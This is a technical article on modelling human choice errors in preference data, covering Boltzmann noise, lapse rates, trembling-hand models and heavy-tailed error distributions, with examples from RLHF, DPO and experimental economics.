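# Lapses, slips and heavy-tailed errors in human choice data

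## What are lapses and slips, and why does Boltzmann noise almost rule them out?

A lapse is a choice that someone makes without regard to the value of the options. Suppose a person's job is to compare two chatbot answers and click the better one. The question is how to store cooked rice. The left-hand answer is correct, and the right-hand answer recommends leaving the pan on the counter for three days. The person reads both and thinks the right-hand answer is much worse, but clicks it anyway because their last four clicks were on the right and their hand was already there. The database now records the dangerous answer as preferred, and nothing in the entry distinguishes this lapse from a considered judgement.

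A person who makes such an error is unlikely to catch it later. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer but labeled it as the person's selection. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. The test was hard because the page showed only one answer, with no other to compare it to, but an ordinary annotation job doesn't show people their selection again at all.

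### From choices to values

Choice data record the options and which one a person took. For chatbots, a record usually holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. It doesn't show how strongly the person preferred the answer, so researchers infer that from frequencies. If people take A over B 55 times in 100, they probably value A a little more, and if they take it 99 times, they probably value it a lot more. This inference requires an assumption about how often a person who values A more will still end up with B.

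The usual assumption is Boltzmann noise, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta v_j}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of option $i$ to the chooser, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses completely at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity they always take the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes. With two options the formula shrinks to

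$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta(v_A - v_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

which statisticians call the logit or Bradley-Terry model. Choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value: double every value, halve $\beta$, and all the probabilities stay the same. So it is convenient to fold the two into one number, the value gap $d = \beta(v_A - v_B)$, which measures how much more the chooser values A in units of the noise. With $\beta$ set to 1, $d$ is just the difference in value.

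*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this formula to learn from people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Most reward models, which learn to predict human approval and are then used to train chatbots, also rely on it. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, uses it to turn votes into a leaderboard. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Arena log, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, which corresponds to a value gap of about 0.6. That figure is an average over all kinds of prompts, and the gap between a correct answer and a dangerous one can be many times larger.

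### How fast errors vanish

Under Boltzmann noise, people choose the worse option 11.9% of the time at a gap of 2, or about one time in eight. The rate falls to 0.67% at a gap of 5, one in 150, and to 0.0045% at a gap of 10, one in 22,000. Once the gap is large, the error rate $\sigma(-d)$ is almost exactly $e^{-d}$, so each further unit divides it by about 2.7.

One in 22,000 is a very demanding standard for a person with a mouse. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over an average comparison. At that pace 22,000 comparisons take between 18 and 31 hours of clicking without a break, and the formula allows one error in all that time if every comparison has a gap of 10. (The team did not believe this either, and assumed a 10% chance of a random response.)

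Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at 148 to 1, and B to C at 148 to 1, the model puts A over C at about 22,000 to 1, even if nobody has compared A and C directly. The extreme error rates are therefore extrapolated from moderate ones, and they are only as accurate as the formula. Bakshi and colleagues found the formula inaccurate even at the small gaps typical of the Arena, where votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied.

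*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for using a formula with this property. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The one that adds no further assumptions has the highest entropy, meaning its probabilities are as spread out as the condition allows. In that pattern, the logarithm of each option's probability is a constant plus $\beta$ times its value, which is the Boltzmann formula. A person who falls further short has a lower $\beta$.

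The derivation limits how much value a person may lose on average. An error that loses ten units uses up ten times as much of that limit as an error that loses one, so errors with large losses have to be rare. This is a sensible model of someone who takes more care when more is at stake, but a poor model of misclicks, because there is no obvious reason for the chance of hitting the wrong button to depend on how bad the wrong answer is.

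The same formula also describes a random-utility model, in which the chooser adds a random error to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. For two options, Boltzmann noise corresponds to a difference in errors that follows the logistic distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. The normal distribution, the other common choice, makes large errors even rarer because its tails are thinner.

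### Where the randomness enters

Chance can enter a decision when a person selects a preference, when they calculate the values of the options, or when they act, and economists have a model for each stage. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared the three models on two groups of 46 people, who each made 90 choices between pairs of risky options.

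In the random preference model, a person's taste varies randomly between decisions, for example from cautious to bolder, but they apply it without error. In the Fechner model, taste is stable and the calculation is noisy. Boltzmann noise is usually interpreted this way. In the tremble model, the person knows what they want but does something else with some constant probability. Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments*, define a tremble as a decision made completely at random, whatever the values of the explanatory variables. The best-fitting model in the comparison by Loomes and colleagues combined random preferences with a tremble, so variation in taste did not account for everything the trembles captured.

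Misclicks happen at the action stage. Inattention happens earlier, at the calculation stage, when a rater who has stopped reading never works out the values and clicks something to get to the next page. The two look the same in the data, so the word "lapse" covers both. Misreading also happens at the calculation stage, but its effects vary. A rater who skims the prompt and judges the answers against the wrong question chooses almost at random, while one who reads "which is worse" as "which is better" reliably makes the reverse of the correct choice. A larger value gap does not protect against any of these errors.

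Slip is a narrower term than lapse. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, reviewed roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action that was not what the person intended. In one example, a driver means to stop at the fish store but follows the habitual route home instead. The rater whose hand went to the right for a fifth time made much the same error. Norman excludes errors in choosing goals and making decisions, so a slip is a lapse in carrying out a choice the person has already made.

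Other fields define these terms a little differently. Reason, in the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, reserves "lapse" for failures of memory, such as when a nurse gives a dose late. Perception researchers use the word in the broad sense. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* describes lapses, or "button-press errors", as errors that do not depend on the stimulus, and attributes them to lost concentration or to forgetting which button means what. They are easiest to see on easy trials, which an attentive person should never get wrong. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* is stricter and counts only the errors that would remain however easy the trial became, because a mistake on an experiment's easiest trial may just mean that the trial was not easy enough. For preferences, the equivalent is the error rate that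 remains as the value gap grows without limit.

### What is not a lapse

Someone who picks the worse answer because they believe it is better has made what Reason calls a mistake, not a lapse, because they acted as they planned but the plan was wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that raters may reward a confident tone when the content is false. Their choice then follows their values, given what they believe. The distinction matters for modelling because a misinformed rater who is asked the same question again gives the same answer, and a more careful, less noisy rater with the same false belief gives it more consistently. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) therefore uses separate quantities for the labeller's belief and the noise in their choices.

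Close calls are also different from lapses and slips. When the value gap is near zero, the person has no real preference and answers arbitrarily if forced to choose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists such forced responses among the common failures of preference collection and recommends an "unsure" button. Arena voters can call a tie, and do so in 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between versions of the same model. Boltzmann noise handles close calls well, since it predicts an even split at a gap of zero, and the "wrong" answer is almost as good as the "right" one.

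A change of mind can also make a rater contradict earlier choices. Someone who liked long answers in the morning but is sick of them by the afternoon is acting on their values both times. When the question is repeated, the new answer should persist after a change of mind, whereas the old one comes back after a slip. However, Wu cites experiments in which people failed to notice that their choice between two faces had been swapped, and the swapped preference carried over into their later choices. This suggests that a slip could become a real preference if the person sees it presented back to them as their own decision.

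A single record is not enough to distinguish these. A model of noise has to assign a probability to all of them at once, and the probability it gives the rare, flagrant errors matters a great deal.

### The pull of a choice

Researchers normally fit values by maximum likelihood: they look for the values under which the recorded choices were most probable. Each choice contributes the logarithm of its own probability, and the slope of that logarithm with respect to the value gap measures how strongly the choice moves the fit. Call this slope the pull of the choice. Let $d$ be positive when the recorded choice agrees with the model and negative when it contradicts it. Under Boltzmann noise the choice has probability $\sigma(d)$, and so

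$$\text{pull} = \frac{\partial}{\partial d}\log \sigma(d) = \frac{e^{-d}}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(-d)$$

The pull equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice.

| Value gap $d$ of the recorded choice | Probability of that choice | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (agrees strongly) | 99.9955% | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.119 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.881 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.993 |
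| −10 (contradicts strongly) | 0.0045% | 0.99995 |

The more strongly a choice contradicts the fitted gap, the closer its pull comes to the maximum of 1. At a gap of 10, a contradicting choice pulls about 22,000 times as hard as an agreeing one. Suppose a rater sees the rice answers 100 times, values the correct one 10 more than the other, and slips once. The pulls balance where $99\,\sigma(-d) = \sigma(d)$, which gives a fitted gap of $\log 99$, or about 4.6, less than half the true gap.

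The same quantity appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO takes every reported comparison as correct, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) observes. It weights the training step for each comparison by $\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is now the gap according to the model being trained. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) shows that as a flipped label contradicts the model more and more, its influence levels off at a constant above zero. The influence of one bad label therefore cannot grow without limit, but DPO never starts discounting the label as a probable accident.

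Suppose a Bayesian analyst considers two hypotheses, that the correct answer is worth 10 more to the rater than the dangerous one, and that it is worth 10 less. The click on the dangerous answer had a probability of 0.0045% under the first hypothesis, which is true, and 99.9955% under the second, so it multiplies the odds against the true preference by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An analyst who was 1,000 to 1 sure of the truth before the click would be 22 to 1 sure of the opposite after it.

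Lowering $\beta$ helps the model allow for occasional slips, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) found that setting $\beta$ too high is particularly harmful when inferring what people want. But lowering $\beta$ raises the error rate at every gap, so the model treats the rater as more careless about every choice. To allow a 1% chance of error at a gap of 10, $\beta$ has to fall from 1 to 0.46, which raises the error rate at a gap of 2 from 11.9% to 28.5%.

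The two main remedies change the shape of the error curve instead. The first adds a lapse rate, a fixed share of choices made without regard to the options' values, so the chance of picking the worse option never drops below a set level, however wide the gap in value. The second uses heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of a large mistake keeps falling toward zero as the gap widens, but more slowly than exponentially.

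## How do lapse-rate and trembling-hand models work?

A lapse-rate model treats every choice as if the person first tossed a biased coin. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ they choose by their values, with the usual Boltzmann noise. With probability $\varepsilon$, the lapse rate, they ignore the values and take any of the $K$ options with equal chance. The probability of option $i$ is therefore a mixture:

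$$P(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta v_j}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

The second term puts a floor under every option. However bad an answer is, its probability never drops below $\varepsilon/K$.

The floor hardly affects choices between options of similar value. A lapse rate of 2% allows a 1% chance of error at a gap of 10, but raises the error rate at a gap of 2 only from 11.9% to 12.7%. Lowering $\beta$ enough to allow the same 1% at a gap of 10 raises the error rate at a gap of 2 to 28.5%.

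### Lapses and flips

Some models describe the same errors with a flip rate $f$, the share of two-option answers recorded the wrong way round. Let $p = \sigma(d)$ be the Boltzmann probability of choosing A. The record shows A if the person chose A and nothing went wrong, or if they chose B and the answer flipped:

$$P(A) = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = (1-2f)\,p + f$$

The lapse model with two options gives

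$$P(A) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

The two lines are identical for every $p$ when $f = \varepsilon/2$. The factor of two arises because half of all random clicks land on the answer the rater would have picked anyway. So choice data alone can't distinguish a rater who clicks at random one time in ten from a rater who reverses their answer one time in twenty. The equivalence holds only up to $\varepsilon = 1$, where the flip rate is one half. A rater who read the instructions backwards and reverses nearly every answer has a flip rate close to 1, which no lapse rate can match.

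Halving the lapse rate to get the share of wrong records works only with two options. If a lapse records one of the $K$ options uniformly at random, the share of wrong records is $\varepsilon(K-1)/K$, so a 10% lapse rate over four options produces 7.5% wrong records, not 5%. The larger problem is that with more than two options, a record can be wrong in more than one way. A rater who reads "best of four" as "worst of four" always picks the worst answer, while a rater whose finger slips hits the button next to the intended one. A uniform lapse model fits neither error, because it gives each wrong answer the same 2.5%.

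### Separate floors for left and right

Lapses may also favour one side, as they do for the rater whose hand keeps going to the right. Psychophysics, the study of how judgements depend on physical stimuli, has a standard curve that allows for this. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* fits it to rats that judge whether flashes or beeps come at a high or a low rate:

$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x)$$

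Here $x$ is the number of events in one second, $F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\psi$ is the probability of answering "high". This probability approaches a lower asymptote of $\gamma$ for very slow sequences and an upper asymptote of $1-\lambda$ for very fast ones.

The curve is still a lapse model. The total lapse rate is $\gamma + \lambda$, and a fraction $\gamma/(\gamma+\lambda)$ of the lapses are "high" responses. If $\gamma = \lambda = \varepsilon/2$ and $F$ is the logistic curve, the model reduces to the two-option formula above. If $\psi$ is the probability of clicking the right-hand answer, a rater with $\gamma = 0.08$ and $\lambda = 0.02$ lapses 10% of the time and clicks the right-hand answer in four out of five lapses. This rater errs on 8% of the pairs where the left-hand answer is far better, but on only 2% of those where the right-hand answer is far better. If the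 software randomises which answer appears on which side, the average error rate is 5% whichever answer is better, and the simple uniform model is adequate again.

A preference for one side can also arise without lapses. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* includes a separate parameter that shifts the curve sideways. For a rater, this is equivalent to adding a small bonus to whichever option is on the right. The bonus decides close calls and has almost no effect on easy ones, whereas a bias in the lapses affects easy pairs too.

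Readers who move between fields can misread the symbols. In many perception experiments, the vertical axis shows the proportion of correct answers. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives $\gamma$ as 0.5 for a forced choice between two alternatives, because people who perceive nothing still guess right half the time. This $\gamma$ measures guessing, not slips. The $\lambda$ in the same formula is the error rate on very easy trials, so what a perception researcher calls a lapse rate of 5% is a lapse rate $\varepsilon$ of 10% in the uniform model. According to the same paper, researchers often set $\lambda$ to zero to simplify their simulations.

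### How the model treats a contradictory choice

Take the rater with the two answers about cooked rice and suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The fitted gap in favour of the correct answer is 5, and the record shows a click on the dangerous one. That click could have come about in two ways. The rater could have lapsed and landed on the wrong side, which has probability 0.05. Or they could have weighed the answers and erred through ordinary noise, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.0067 = 0.006$. By Bayes' rule,

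$$P(\text{lapse} \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.006} = 0.89$$

The same number determines how far the choice moves the fit. Differentiating the log-likelihood gives

$$\text{pull} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon/2} = P(\text{not a lapse} \mid \text{choice}) \times \sigma(-d)$$

This is the Boltzmann pull multiplied by the probability that the person was paying attention. At a gap of −5 it is $0.99 \times 0.11$, or about 0.11, compared with 0.99 under plain Boltzmann noise.

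| Value gap $d$ of the recorded choice | Probability of that choice | Chance that it was a lapse | Pull, Boltzmann only | Pull, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (agrees strongly) | 95.0% | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 0.06 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 15.7% | 0.32 | 0.881 | 0.601 |
| −5 | 5.6% | 0.89 | 0.993 | 0.107 |
| −10 (contradicts strongly) | 5.0% | 0.999 | 0.99995 | 0.0008 |

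The pull rises to a peak of 0.63 at a gap of about −1.5 and then falls. Statisticians call a fitting method redescending when a choice's pull falls to zero as the choice increasingly contradicts the model. Fitting with Boltzmann noise is not redescending, because the pull rises to 1 and stays there.

The lapse rate also limits how far one answer can shift an analyst's beliefs. With a 10% lapse rate, no hypothesis about the rater's values can give a choice a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05, so a single answer can't shift the odds between two hypotheses by more than 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. In the earlier example, one slip took the analyst from 1,000 to 1 sure of the rater's true preference to 22 to 1 sure of the opposite. With the lapse rate, the same slip leaves them about 53 to 1 sure of the truth, and it would take three such slips to change their mind.

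This protection also slows learning from good data, because the limit of 19 to 1 applies to honest answers as well. Large gaps become hard to tell apart. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rater picks the better answer 94.4% of the time at a gap of 5 and 95.0% of the time at a gap of 10. Suppose again that the rater sees the rice answers 100 times and slips once. Under Boltzmann noise, the estimated gap was 4.6, which was too low. With a lapse rate of 2%, lapses alone predict one error in 100, so the fit keeps improving as the gap grows and never reaches a best value. The data then show only that the gap is large, and estimating its size requires other comparisons or a prior.

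Redescending methods are also sensitive to the starting values. If these are badly wrong, the correct answers look like lapses and do very little to correct the estimates. When many comparisons share the same parameters, the likelihood can have several peaks, and the software may stop at the wrong one.

### From trembling hands to statistics

Economists first used trembles as a thought experiment. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This definition barely constrains what players plan to do in situations that never arise. For example, a shop can threaten a ruinous price war against any newcomer, and if the threat keeps everyone away, the shop never has to carry it out.

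An earlier definition by the economist Reinhard Selten ruled out many such threats but not every unreasonable plan. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, replaced it with a stricter one. In the new definition, each player has a small chance of making any wrong move, so play occasionally reaches every part of the game. A "perfect" equilibrium, now usually called trembling-hand perfect, is a limit of the equilibria under those conditions as the chance of error shrinks to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one if players remember what they knew and did earlier in the game.

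Selten's definition leaves open how likely one mistake is relative to another, and that can change the answer. Imagine that two players each press one of three buttons at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table:

| | Second player presses 1 | Second player presses 2 | Second player presses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player presses 1** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **First player presses 2** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
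| **First player presses 3** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Both players do best if they both press 1. But if each expects the other to press 2, neither gains by switching, so both pressing 2 is also a Nash equilibrium. Uniform trembles don't eliminate this equilibrium. If the second player's hand slips to 1 and to 3 with the same small probability $\delta$ each, the first player expects $-7\delta$ from pressing 2 and $-8\delta$ from pressing 1, so stays with 2.

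Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, defined a "proper" equilibrium, in which mistakes that lower a player's payoff more must be much rarer than those that lower it less, by a factor that grows without limit as the trembles shrink. Slipping from 2 to 3 lowers a player's payoff by 7, while slipping from 2 to 1 barely changes it. Slips to 3 therefore become negligible relative to slips to 1, so pressing 1 becomes the better reply and the bad equilibrium is ruled out. Myerson proved that proper equilibria always exist and are all perfect in Selten's sense.

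The two remedies for preference data differ in the same way. A uniform lapse rate makes a terrible mistake as likely as a harmless one. Boltzmann noise is closer to Myerson's condition, since for any fixed difference in severity, the milder mistake becomes increasingly common relative to the more severe one as $\beta$ rises. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that Myerson's thought experiment gives no reason why severe mistakes should be so much rarer, which is a question for experiments.

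In these games the tremble shrinks to zero at the end of the argument. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, kept it and estimated its size. Researchers who compared theories of risky choice had usually counted how many people answered exactly as a theory allowed and ignored any pattern in the remaining answers. A constant error rate makes those answers informative. Suppose a theory allows only two patterns over three questions, left every time or right every time, and that people give the wrong answer 10% of the time. A person who truly prefers left answers left, left, right with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$, and a person who truly prefers right does so with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009$. Although these answers don't fit the theory, they favour a true preference for left by nine to one. With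 a constant error rate, the theory also predicts that a stray "right" from someone who prefers left should be equally common on all three questions, which researchers can check.

The error in this model is a flip rate, since a mistake means naming the option one likes less. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, worked out what follows when a researcher fits it to one person. If a set of values contradicts $m$ of that person's $N$ choices, the log-likelihood is

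$$m \log f + (N-m)\log(1-f)$$

which is highest at $f = m/N$. As long as the values get more than half the choices right, the best ones are simply those that contradict the fewest. A choice that contradicts them at a gap of 10 counts no more than one that contradicts them at a gap of 0.1. The likelihood is a staircase with no slopes to climb, so Carbone and Hey had to use a randomised search that can miss the top.

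Carbone and Hey compared this constant error with "white noise", a normally distributed error added to the difference in value between the two options. Their data came from 80 people who answered 100 questions about pairs of gambles, then answered the same 100 several days later in a new order with left and right swapped. Each person played out one randomly drawn question for real money. Carbone and Hey combined each kind of error with nine theories of preference. After a penalty for extra parameters, constant error generally did better, but the rankings varied a great deal from person to person. For two of the first four subjects, all nine constant-error models ranked above all nine white-noise models in the first session. For another, white-noise models took eight of the top nine places. Most of the nine theories extend the same basic one, so their ranks tend to move together, which makes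 people look more sharply divided than they may be. The comparison also treated each person as making only one kind of error.

### Why a tremble needs a second source of noise

Loomes and colleagues allowed models of noise to be combined. Each of their 92 subjects faced 45 problems twice, and the study tested its three models of noise with each of two theories of how people value a gamble, while allowing for differences between people. Under expected utility, people weight each outcome by its probability. Rank-dependent theory lets them give extra weight to the best or worst outcomes. Random preferences with a tremble was the best combination of noise models, and it fitted best with rank-dependent theory.

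The raw choices show why neither part was enough on its own. When people met a problem for the second time, they reversed their first choice in 18.3% of cases. Suppose first that constant errors cause all of this, and that each answer is wrong with probability $e$ whatever the question. A reversal happens when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, so

$$2e(1-e) = 0.183 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.10$$

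About one choice in ten would be a mistake.

Some of the problems test a constant error rate directly because one option dominated the other, meaning it was at least as good in every respect and better in some. Nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose the dominated option. A constant error rate of 10% predicts that people would choose it in about 94 of the 920 decisions where it was available, but they did so in 13 (1.4%).

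A tremble alone therefore overpredicts dominated choices about sevenfold. Random preferences alone predict none, because a person whose taste for risk varies from one moment to the next still always prefers the dominating option. Adding a small tremble to random preferences accounts for the 13 dominated choices, while varying tastes account for most of the reversals. If half of all lapses land on the better option, a 1.4% rate of dominated choices implies a lapse rate of about 2.8%, which would produce reversals on only 2.8% of repeated problems.

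Boltzmann noise with a tremble can also reproduce both figures. With a lapse rate of 2.8%, a gap of 2.3 on the ordinary problems gives 18.3% reversals, and a very wide gap on the dominance problems gives 1.4% errors. The very wide gap is hard to justify, because a dominated gamble may be worth only slightly less than its rival, and noise in the calculation of value should then produce plenty of errors. People avoid those errors because the comparison is easy to see, so a Fechner model needs an extra assumption that noise shrinks when dominance is obvious.

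A pure tremble makes errors equally likely whether two options are nearly equivalent or far apart, so it is too crude to be a full theory of choice. It is useful as an addition to another model because it keeps a few anomalous choices from counting as evidence against someone's underlying preferences in the estimation. Bland, Conte and Moffatt describe in *Experimental Data and Econometrics* how the field came to use trembles this way.

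Loomes and colleagues also found that trembles became less frequent as subjects gained experience, and that choices moved closer to expected utility. A single lapse rate for a whole session is therefore too low for early choices and too high for late ones. If the rate fell from 6% to 2%, for example, a contradictory choice at a gap of 5 would be a lapse with probability 0.83 at the start of the session and 0.60 at the end.

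### Testing for a tremble

Before adding a tremble, a researcher may want to know whether the data call for one. Moffatt and Peters applied three classical tests to experiments with two possible responses. In each, the null hypothesis is that $\varepsilon = 0$:

- The likelihood-ratio test fits the model with and without a tremble and asks whether the tremble improves the fit by more than chance would.
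- The Wald test fits only the model with a tremble and compares the estimate of $\varepsilon$ with its standard error.
- The Lagrange multiplier test fits only the model without a tremble and asks whether the fit would start to improve if $\varepsilon$ rose slightly above zero.

The third test makes it easy to see where the evidence comes from. If the model without a tremble gave a recorded choice probability $p$, the slope of that choice's log-likelihood at $\varepsilon = 0$ is

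$$\frac{1}{2p} - 1$$

A choice that agrees strongly with the model contributes about −0.5, and one the model predicts at even odds contributes nothing. A choice that contradicts the model contributes about 74 at a gap of 5 and about 11,000 at a gap of 10. A few strongly contradictory choices can therefore determine the result, and the approximations behind the test are reliable only with a lot of data.

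Detecting a tremble also requires a theory that links the gaps on many questions, so that one small set of parameters has to explain both the close calls and the easy ones. With only one question, a smaller gap explains the errors as well as a tremble does. For example, if the only data come from the rater who saw the rice answers 100 times and slipped once, the model without a tremble fits a gap of 4.6 and gives the slip a probability of 1%. The slip then contributes +49 to the slope and the other 99 choices contribute −49 in total, so the test finds no evidence of a tremble.

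A lapse rate can't be negative, so the null hypothesis of a zero lapse rate lies on the edge of the possible values. Standard tests assume that an estimate can miss the truth in either direction. When the true lapse rate is zero, a rate slightly below zero would best fit roughly half of all large samples, but the estimate stops at zero. The likelihood-ratio statistic is then zero in those samples and follows its usual distribution in the rest. In *Random effects probit*, a message to a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, Arulampalam (2002) describes the same situation for another parameter that can't go below zero, and concludes that a 5% test should use the critical value normally meant for 10%. For the likelihood-ratio test, this lowers the threshold from 3.84 to 2.71. A researcher who keeps the usual threshold is actually running a 2.5% test and will miss some real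 trembles.

Arulampalam prefers the likelihood-ratio test to the Wald test because the likelihood-ratio result doesn't depend on how the researcher writes the parameter. This also matters for trembles, because software often estimates the log-odds of $\varepsilon$ to keep $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. A lapse rate of zero then has log-odds of minus infinity, so a Wald test on the log-odds can't test whether the rate is zero.

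Moffatt and Peters extended their method to panel data, in which each person makes many choices. If a model assumes that everyone has the same tastes, the choices of a person with unusual but steady tastes will repeatedly look like trembles. A model that lets tastes differ between people avoids this error.

### Rates that differ between people

Carelessness also varies between people. Suppose one rater lapses 2% of the time and another lapses 18% of the time, but an analyst assigns both the average rate of 10%. When either rater contradicts the model at a gap of 5, the analyst puts the chance of a lapse at 0.89. The correct figure is 0.60 for the careful rater and 0.94 for the careless one, so the analyst gives too little weight to the careful rater's contradicting choices and slightly too much to the careless rater's. Differing rates also make lapses cluster within people. If these two raters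 make the same number of choices, any two choices by the same person are both lapses 1.64 times as often as they would be if both raters had the 10% rate.

One solution is to give each person their own tremble rate and estimate how those rates are distributed. Bland (2020), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, did this for repeated two-player games. Researchers start with a list of strategies, such as cooperating until the other player stops, and estimate what share of people follow each one. The standard method assumed that everyone trembles at the same rate. Bland compared 60 specifications, and the one that performed best had six strategies and let the distribution of tremble rates differ between strategies.

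That result may mean that people who follow one strategy are more careless than people who follow another. Or it may mean that some strategies on the list poorly describe what their supposed followers do, so the model counts deliberate moves as trembles. An estimate of $\varepsilon$ includes everything that the rest of the model fails to predict, which is one reason $\varepsilon$ is hard to measure.

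In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) fitted a lapse rate in every model they compared, including their neural networks. In one task, people see a few numbers from an unknown computer program and judge which others it would produce. Given 66 and 78, a Bayesian model puts a probability of 0.53 on the rule "multiples of 6", which most people miss or find less compelling. A lapse rate reduces the penalty for the model's errors, but it can't predict what people will answer instead, because it only moves every prediction towards an even split. Lake and colleagues then trained a network to imitate the Bayesian model and trained it further on human answers. The network predicted new answers far better than the Bayesian model, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.66, so a good part of what had looked like noise around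 the Bayesian model followed a pattern.

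## How do heavy-tailed error distributions differ from a lapse rate?

A lapse-rate model explains terrible choices by assuming that on some trials the person ignores the values of the options. A heavy-tailed error model assumes that the person weighs the options on every trial, with some error, and that very large errors are more common than under Boltzmann noise.

### From errors to choice curves

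In a random-utility model with two options, only the difference between their random errors matters. Call that difference $e$ and suppose it is symmetric around zero. The person picks A when $d + e > 0$, so

$$P(A) = P(e > -d) = F(d)$$

where $F(d)$ is the probability that $e$ is below $d$. The distribution of the error therefore fixes the whole choice curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model along these lines. It starts with random scores for chatbot answers and arrives at Bradley-Terry only under particular assumptions about how the scores vary.

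Logistic errors give Boltzmann noise, and normal errors give the probit model. Liu proposed the "robit" model in 2004, which uses the Student-t distribution instead. Its extra parameter, the degrees of freedom $\nu$, sets how heavy the tails are: at large gaps, the error rate falls in proportion to $1/d^{\nu}$. As $\nu$ goes to infinity, robit turns into probit. With $\nu$ at about 7 it approximates the logistic model, according to *Parameter Expansion and Efficient Inference* (2011). At $\nu = 1$ the errors follow the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance, and the choice curve is

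$$P(A) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan d}{\pi}$$

With a gap of 10 between the options and unit scale, a person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices under logistic errors, once in 940 under Student-t errors with $\nu = 3$, and once in 32 under Cauchy errors. Doubling a large gap roughly squares the error rate under logistic errors, but only halves it under Cauchy errors.

All of these models reduce what a person feels about two options to one utility gap and one error. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, object that this hides the difference between conflict and indifference. A person may be torn between saving 1,000 people and saving their own mother, but won't care whether they save an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A random-utility model treats both kinds of indecision as noise. Heavier tails don't help distinguish them,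 because they mostly change the choice curve at large gaps.

### Matching the curves at a small gap

Comparing the distributions at unit scale is a little unfair, because one unit means a different amount of spread for each. The next table rescales each curve to give an error rate of 11.9% at a gap of 2. The last column adds a 5% lapse rate to Boltzmann noise, with $\beta$ raised to 1.10 to give the same error rate at that gap.

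| Value gap | Logistic | Student-t, $\nu = 3$ | Cauchy | Lapse rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 25.8% | 21.2% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.26% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.034% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 100 | almost zero | 0.0003% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

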